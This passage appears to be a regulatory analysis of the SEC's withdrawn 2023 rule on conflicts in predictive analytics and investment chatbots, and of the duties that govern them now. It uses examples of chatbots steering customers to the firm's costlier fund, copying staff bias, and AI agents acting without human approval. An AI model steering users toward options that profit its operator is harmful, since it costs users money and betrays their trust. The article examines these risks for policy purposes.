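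The SEC expected the amount of compliance work to depend on the technology a firm used. A firm with a few simple models could write short descriptions and run simple tests, while a firm whose machine learning systems ran without staff involvement might need detailed logs and special training for its engineers. But because the proposed rule's definition of covered technology included spreadsheets, even a small adviser that used no AI could have had to write policies and review them every year.

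### Why the SEC did not accept disclosure alone

Existing law often lets an adviser keep a conflict of interest if clients understand it and consent. The SEC argued that disclosure and consent work badly for predictive technology. Software can spread a conflict to many investors faster than a firm can send them disclosures. An explanation of a complex model that keeps learning might be long, technical and soon out of date. If the model is opaque, the firm may not know what to disclose. The SEC added that disclosure may not help when the problem lies in human psychology rather than a lack of information.

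The argument from speed is the weakest of these, because a chatbot that can recommend a fund to 100,000 people can also show all of them a notice. Complexity does not always prevent clear disclosure either. A firm can say "We earn more if you choose this fund" however complicated its software is. The SEC had a better case where the firm does not understand its own model, or where a prompt gets customers to act on impulse. A customer may know that an app makes money from her trades and still respond to a well-timed notification.

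The SEC's main real example was the 2022 case over Charles Schwab's robo-adviser, whose cash holdings allegedly guaranteed revenue for an affiliate. According to the SEC, Schwab also did not tell clients that, because they paid no fee, it held more of their money in cash than other services did. The case is good evidence that automated advice can serve the firm at its clients' expense, but much weaker evidence about AI, because the cash levels were preset and no model had learned to favour the firm.

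The SEC could already act on Schwab's failure to disclose, so the proposed rule would have mattered most if Schwab had disclosed everything. Even then, Schwab would have had to check whether the cash levels put its own interest first and, if so, fix the problem.

### Conflicted answers and false answers

The customer with $10,000 loses the same $55 whatever the reason for the chatbot's suggestion, but the reason mattered under the rule. Suppose first that the chatbot takes the firm's revenue into account. That is plainly a conflict, even if everything in the reply is true. For example, the chatbot might state the fund's fee and holdings correctly but never mention the cheaper fund.

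The result would probably have been the same if the chatbot had received no revenue figures but had learned from the firm's sales staff, who habitually promoted in-house funds. The SEC expected testing to reveal cases where software had copied a firm's habit of favouring itself.

Now suppose the chatbot looks only for the cheapest fund but uses old data. It has the correct 0.60% fee for the firm's fund but lists the rival fund at 0.70%, because nobody has updated the entry since the rival cut its fee to 0.05%. The SEC described a very similar error and considered it a conflict, whether or not the firm intended it. That is hard to reconcile with the proposed definition, which required the software to take the firm's interest into account, because an outdated fee is just a wrong number. The SEC seems to have looked at whom the error helped, and a firm could have contested this reading.

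Suppose instead that the error favors a rival. The firm's own fund charges 0.05%, but the chatbot's old data lists it at 0.70%, so the chatbot recommends a rival's fund that charges 0.60%. The customer again loses $55. The SEC wrote in a footnote that this kind of error would not be a conflict under the rule, although the firm's other duties would still apply.

The SEC aimed its new rule at self-interested steering, so the rule would probably have covered hallucinations, the false statements that an LLM makes up, only when they served the firm. If the chatbot invented a high fee for the rival's fund, the firm would gain and might have a conflict to fix, but the rule would not apply if the invented fee was for the firm's own fund. At Yale, Gensler argued that brokers and advisers already had to make sure that their AI's recommendations did not rest on hallucinations or inaccurate information.

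## Why was the SEC's rule withdrawn, and what governs investment chatbots now?

The SEC proposed its rule on 26 July 2023 by a vote of 3 to 2, with the two dissenters calling it unnecessary and far too broad. A federal appeals court later narrowed one of the laws behind the proposal. In June 2025, with the dissenters now in the majority, the SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others without giving reasons. Brokers' and advisers' chatbots are still subject to the duties that applied before 2023, but a general-purpose chatbot that answers investment questions may fall outside them.

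### A definition that covered calculators

Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the commission's two Republicans, dissented, and both criticized the definition of covered technology. Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, objected that it could cover spreadsheets, mathematical formulas and everyday software. Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals*, said it could also cover pocket calculators and apps that show how a different mix of stocks, bonds and cash would affect someone's retirement savings. Firms would have had to document why such tools created no conflict of interest, even when that was obvious.

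The dissenters were right that the rule's definition of technology was much wider than the problem. The SEC had justified the rule by the speed, opacity and personal targeting of predictive technology, and most spreadsheets have none of these. The SEC did have a reason to include simpler tools, since a spreadsheet that ranks funds by what they pay the firm can mislead a customer as badly as an LLM can, and it would have let firms use simpler checks for them.

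Peirce also accused the SEC of hostility to technology, which is hard to reconcile with her complaint that the rule covered almost everything. She made a better point when she asked whether humans aren't even more complex than AI. Brokers may not know why they prefer a fund, and the SEC doesn't make their firms trace every influence on them. The SEC replied that software can expose far more people to a bias than one broker can.

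### Whether investors can protect themselves

Peirce was most troubled that the rule would not have let firms resolve a conflict of interest by disclosing it. She thought the SEC was treating investors as unable to resist a well-designed prompt, and she asked how far that argument would extend. As evidence, she cited a footnote in which the SEC wrote that sex, age, height and parents' education help predict a person's attitude to risk. The sentence she quoted is better evidence of how much a firm could infer from personal data, since it is not about who can think for themselves.

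Her question about limits was fair, because advertisers of all kinds use prompts that work on people who know they are looking at an ad. But the SEC's proposal was less paternalistic than she suggested, because it restricted firms' software rather than what customers could buy.

### Whether existing duties were enough

Uyeda argued that the SEC had dealt thoroughly with conflicts of interest in 2019, when it adopted Regulation Best Interest, explained advisers' fiduciary duty and introduced a short form in which firms describe their conflicts to customers. Peirce agreed and suggested guidance or a public roundtable on AI that keeps learning.

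The majority also stressed existing duties. In *Expanding Investor Protection*, Jaime Lizárraga (2023) wrote that the law already required firms to address conflicts, whatever tool they used to reach investors. In the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, Gensler said the rules would require firms to meet their obligations regardless of the technology. The proposal would have added a good deal to current law, though these statements made it sound like a restatement. The ICI, the investment fund industry's trade association, noted that the proposal would have held brokers and advisers to essentially identical standards on conflicts. Republican members of Congress suspected that this was the real aim. In a letter that Wagner's office quoted in *Wagner, Hill, Hagerty, Rounds Slam SEC's Predictive Data Proposal*, they told the SEC not to use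 the attention around AI "as a pretext" for replacing Regulation Best Interest.

Supporters welcomed the proposal's extra reach. James Fallows Tierney, a law professor who has written about game-like trading apps, generally backed it, as did Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

Uyeda partly conceded that Regulation Best Interest left a gap. He wrote that if the SEC was worried about interactions that were not recommendations, it should have limited the proposal to those. A rule covering only brokers' personalized prompts and chatbot replies would have been much harder to call unnecessary, and it would have excluded the calculators and most of what advisers do.

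### What it would have cost

The SEC estimated that a firm with simple technology would spend 25 hours on compliance initially and 12.5 hours a year after that. For a firm with complex technology, it estimated 350 hours and then 175 a year. Peirce could not reconcile these numbers with the work the SEC described, and 350 hours, about nine weeks of one person's time, does seem low for testing a chatbot that customers can ask anything. The SEC had not said when a firm could stop testing, and Peirce asked how a firm could be confident that it had tested enough to find one conflicted factor among thousands.

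The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, which represents brokers, and the Investment Adviser Association opposed the proposal. Some critics expected it to benefit large firms, because smaller competitors would drop useful software or leave the market. The SEC acknowledged that a firm might give up automated advice because of the cost, and that its clients might then pay more.

Nobody could say how often this would happen, because no firm had ever had to comply with such a rule. Customers would have been worse off if their firm dropped a cheap and honest robo-adviser, but not if it dropped a chatbot that kept selling them overpriced funds.

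### The court ruling on private funds

In June 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2024) struck down a set of SEC rules for advisers to private funds (such as hedge funds), which are open mainly to institutions and wealthy people. The SEC had based the rules partly on section 211(h) of the Investment Advisers Act, which Congress added in 2010 to let the SEC restrict certain sales practices and conflicts of interest. Morgan Lewis warned clients in *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC Private Fund Adviser Rules in Full* (2024) that the part of the predictive analytics proposal covering advisers relied on the same section.

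The case depended on the meaning of "investors" in section 211(h). The SEC argued that Congress had deliberately chosen that word over the narrower "retail customers" used nearby, so it included people who invest in private funds. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2024), writing for a three-judge panel in *NA of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*, rejected this argument. He counted at least 30 mentions of "retail customers" in the surrounding section of the Dodd-Frank Act and held that section 211(h) was likewise about retail customers.

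The SEC would probably have had to drop the part of its predictive analytics proposal that covered advisers' dealings with private fund investors. The ruling did not take away the SEC's power to protect ordinary people who use an adviser's chatbot. If anything, the court confirmed that section 211(h) was meant for them, including prospective customers.

The definition of "retail customer", however, could have limited the SEC's authority. A neighbouring subsection defines the term as a person who receives personalized investment advice and uses it mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If that definition also governs section 211(h), firms could have argued that the SEC had no power over prompts sent to customers of self-directed trading apps, who receive no such advice and whom the proposal would have helped most. The part covering brokers relied on a similarly worded section of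 a different law. The court did not rule on that section, but brokers could have used the reasoning. Peirce had already asked at the July 2023 meeting whether the SEC could regulate brokers' interactions that were not recommendations.

The SEC could not easily have relied instead on its power to prevent fraud by advisers. The Fifth Circuit held that the agency must first define the fraudulent practice it wants to prevent, and the court was not persuaded by the SEC's evidence of misconduct, which involved only about 0.05% of advisers. For predictive technology, the SEC's main example was the Schwab case.

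Opponents of a final rule could probably have challenged it in the same court. The Advisers Act lets a petitioner sue where it resides or has its main office, and the court accepted the private funds case because one of the six trade associations that brought it was based in Texas.

### The withdrawal

By mid-2024 the SEC was planning to rewrite the proposal. Its spring 2024 agenda, published in July, listed a new version for October. A second draft would have let the SEC narrow the definition. It would also have addressed one of Uyeda's complaints, that the commission proposed outlandish provisions and then adopted something different that the public had never seen in full.

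The SEC never published the new version. Gensler left on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, and Uyeda became acting chair. Paul Atkins, a former commissioner, took over in April. By then Caroline Crenshaw was the only commissioner left of the three who had voted for the proposal.

The SEC withdrew the proposed rule, along with 13 other proposals, on 12 June 2025. In its notice, the SEC said only that it did not intend to issue final rules on the proposals and would publish a new proposal if it decided to act in any of these areas. It did not mention the dissents, the comment letters or the court ruling.

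The change of leadership most likely explains the withdrawal. The court ruling may have contributed, but it did not bar a rule about advice to ordinary investors. The SEC also withdrew a 2022 proposal on outsourcing by advisers, which Peirce had called unnecessary in the same dissent. It did not withdraw every proposal from Gensler's time, though. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* noted that a joint proposal with the Treasury on verifying customers' identities was not among those withdrawn. The law firm wondered whether the administration wanted that rule for national security reasons or had to coordinate with the Treasury before withdrawing it.

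### What a brokerage's chatbot must do now

In the earlier example, a firm's chatbot suggests the firm's own fund, which charges 0.60%, to a customer with $10,000, although the firm also sells an equivalent fund that charges 0.05%. If the firm is her investment adviser, its fiduciary duty applies to the suggestion, so the advice must be in her best interest even if the firm discloses the conflict.

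If the firm is a broker and the suggestion is a recommendation, Regulation Best Interest requires reasonable care, which includes considering cost. The firm would struggle to defend a fund that costs twelve times as much as its equivalent. But the regulation's provisions on conflicts of interest are poorly suited to chatbots. A broker must reduce conflicts that give an employee an incentive to put the firm's interests or her own ahead of the customer's, such as a higher commission on certain funds, but a chatbot earns no commission. When the only conflict is the firm's own interest in selling its fund, the broker can generally meet these provisions by disclosing it, so the customer is protected mostly by the requirement of reasonable care.

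If a chatbot makes no recommendation but lists the firm's own fund first whenever an investor asks about index funds, only the antifraud rules and FINRA's standards for fair communications may protect her. The SEC wanted its withdrawn rule to fill this gap, which still exists.

FINRA told brokers in a June 2024 notice that its rules apply to generative AI (AI that produces text or images) as they do to any other tool. The rules apply whether the firm builds the software or buys it. A broker must supervise its chatbot and is responsible for what the chatbot tells customers.

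That supervision depends partly on how many people receive a message. If a broker sends the same written message to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, a qualified supervisor generally has to approve it first. A message to 25 or fewer counts as correspondence, which the firm can usually review afterwards. A preset chatbot reply that thousands of customers see needs approval under the first rule. An LLM may word every reply differently, so its replies could count as correspondence and might get less advance review than preset ones, even though they are less predictable. A careful firm would make up for this by testing the LLM before launch.

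In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned about hallucinations and about the risk that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, will act without human approval. It suggested that firms log prompts and replies and record which model version they used. These suggestions aren't binding, but a firm that ignored them would find it harder to show that it had supervised its chatbot.

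Under Atkins, the SEC has relied on examinations. In its priorities for the 2026 fiscal year, published in November 2025, it told examiners to check whether firms describe their AI accurately and supervise its use, and whether automated advice suits the investors who receive it. Like FINRA's report, the priorities create no new duties. The SEC's first rulemaking agenda under Atkins, published in September 2025, did not include a replacement for the withdrawn proposal.

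### False claims about AI

The SEC could punish firms for false claims about their technology without the rule. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over what Gensler called AI washing. Delphia had claimed that it used clients' data to help its AI predict which companies would do well, but the SEC said it could not do this. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

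Such cases have continued since Gensler left. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, for raising over $42 million from investors with false claims about its AI. According to the SEC, contract workers were completing purchases that the founder said the software handled.

This kind of enforcement works only when a firm's description of its AI is false, so it doesn't help a customer whose chatbot works as advertised but steers her to the firm's own fund. It also depends partly on the SEC's marketing rule for advisers, and Morgan Lewis thought the 2024 court ruling might help firms challenge that rule, at least for private funds. Such a challenge would not affect the ban on fraud in the Advisers Act itself.

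### When a general-purpose chatbot counts as an adviser

The customer could also take her question to a general-purpose chatbot. The withdrawn rule would not have covered the company that offers the chatbot, because it is neither a broker nor a registered adviser.

Whether the company should register depends on a definition that Congress wrote in 1940. As Engelhardt quotes it, an investment adviser is anyone who "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others" about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. A chatbot that explains what an index fund is does not meet this definition, but one that tells her to put $10,000 into a named fund is giving advice about a security. The SEC's staff have long read "compensation" broadly enough to include a monthly subscription.

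The company's best argument is that its business is selling a general tool. In 1987 guidance, the SEC's staff said that a person is in the business of giving advice if they present themselves as an adviser, charge separately for advice, or give specific advice more than rarely. An AI company can avoid the first two, but the third is harder to avoid for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because even a tiny share of its conversations adds up to a lot of specific advice.

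Publishers have a separate exclusion. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a man who sold investment newsletters did not have to register, because he offered the same impersonal advice to every reader. A chatbot that asks about a user's age, savings and plans before answering is quite different. The argument for leaving general-purpose chatbots unregistered is therefore strongest when they give general explanations, and it weakens as their replies become more specific and personal.

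A small adviser that sells advice by chatbot can register with the SEC instead of state by state, as long as it runs a working website or app that advises more than one client on an ongoing basis. *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers* (Powell, 2023) reported that the SEC made a second proposal at its July 2023 meeting, about small online advisers. The SEC adopted that proposal in March 2024.

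If the company does not count as an adviser, it owes the customer no fiduciary duty. The antifraud rules still apply, but Rule 10b-5 requires intent or recklessness, which is hard to prove when the misstatement is a false fund fee generated by a model.

### New York's question about who pays

State regulators have begun to ask about recommendations made by AI companies as well as those made by financial firms. In the week before 7 December 2026, the New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises many banks and insurers, requested information on AI agents that deal with consumers. According to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026), its questions cover the agents' uses and risks, the data they use, how firms control them, and cybersecurity. People already use such agents to compare prices, cancel subscriptions and manage their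 money.

The department also wants to know who pays when an AI assistant recommends a credit card or bank account, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026). The request imposes no duties, but the acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said the answers would inform future policy.

A company that earns a fee when someone takes out a credit card its chatbot suggested has much the same conflict of interest as a brokerage whose chatbot favours the firm's own fund. The SEC's rules do not apply to the credit card suggestion, because a credit card is not a security. In 2024 the CFPB warned that comparison sites may break the ban on abusive practices if they steer people towards products that earn the site more, but it withdrew that warning, along with other guidance, in May 2025.
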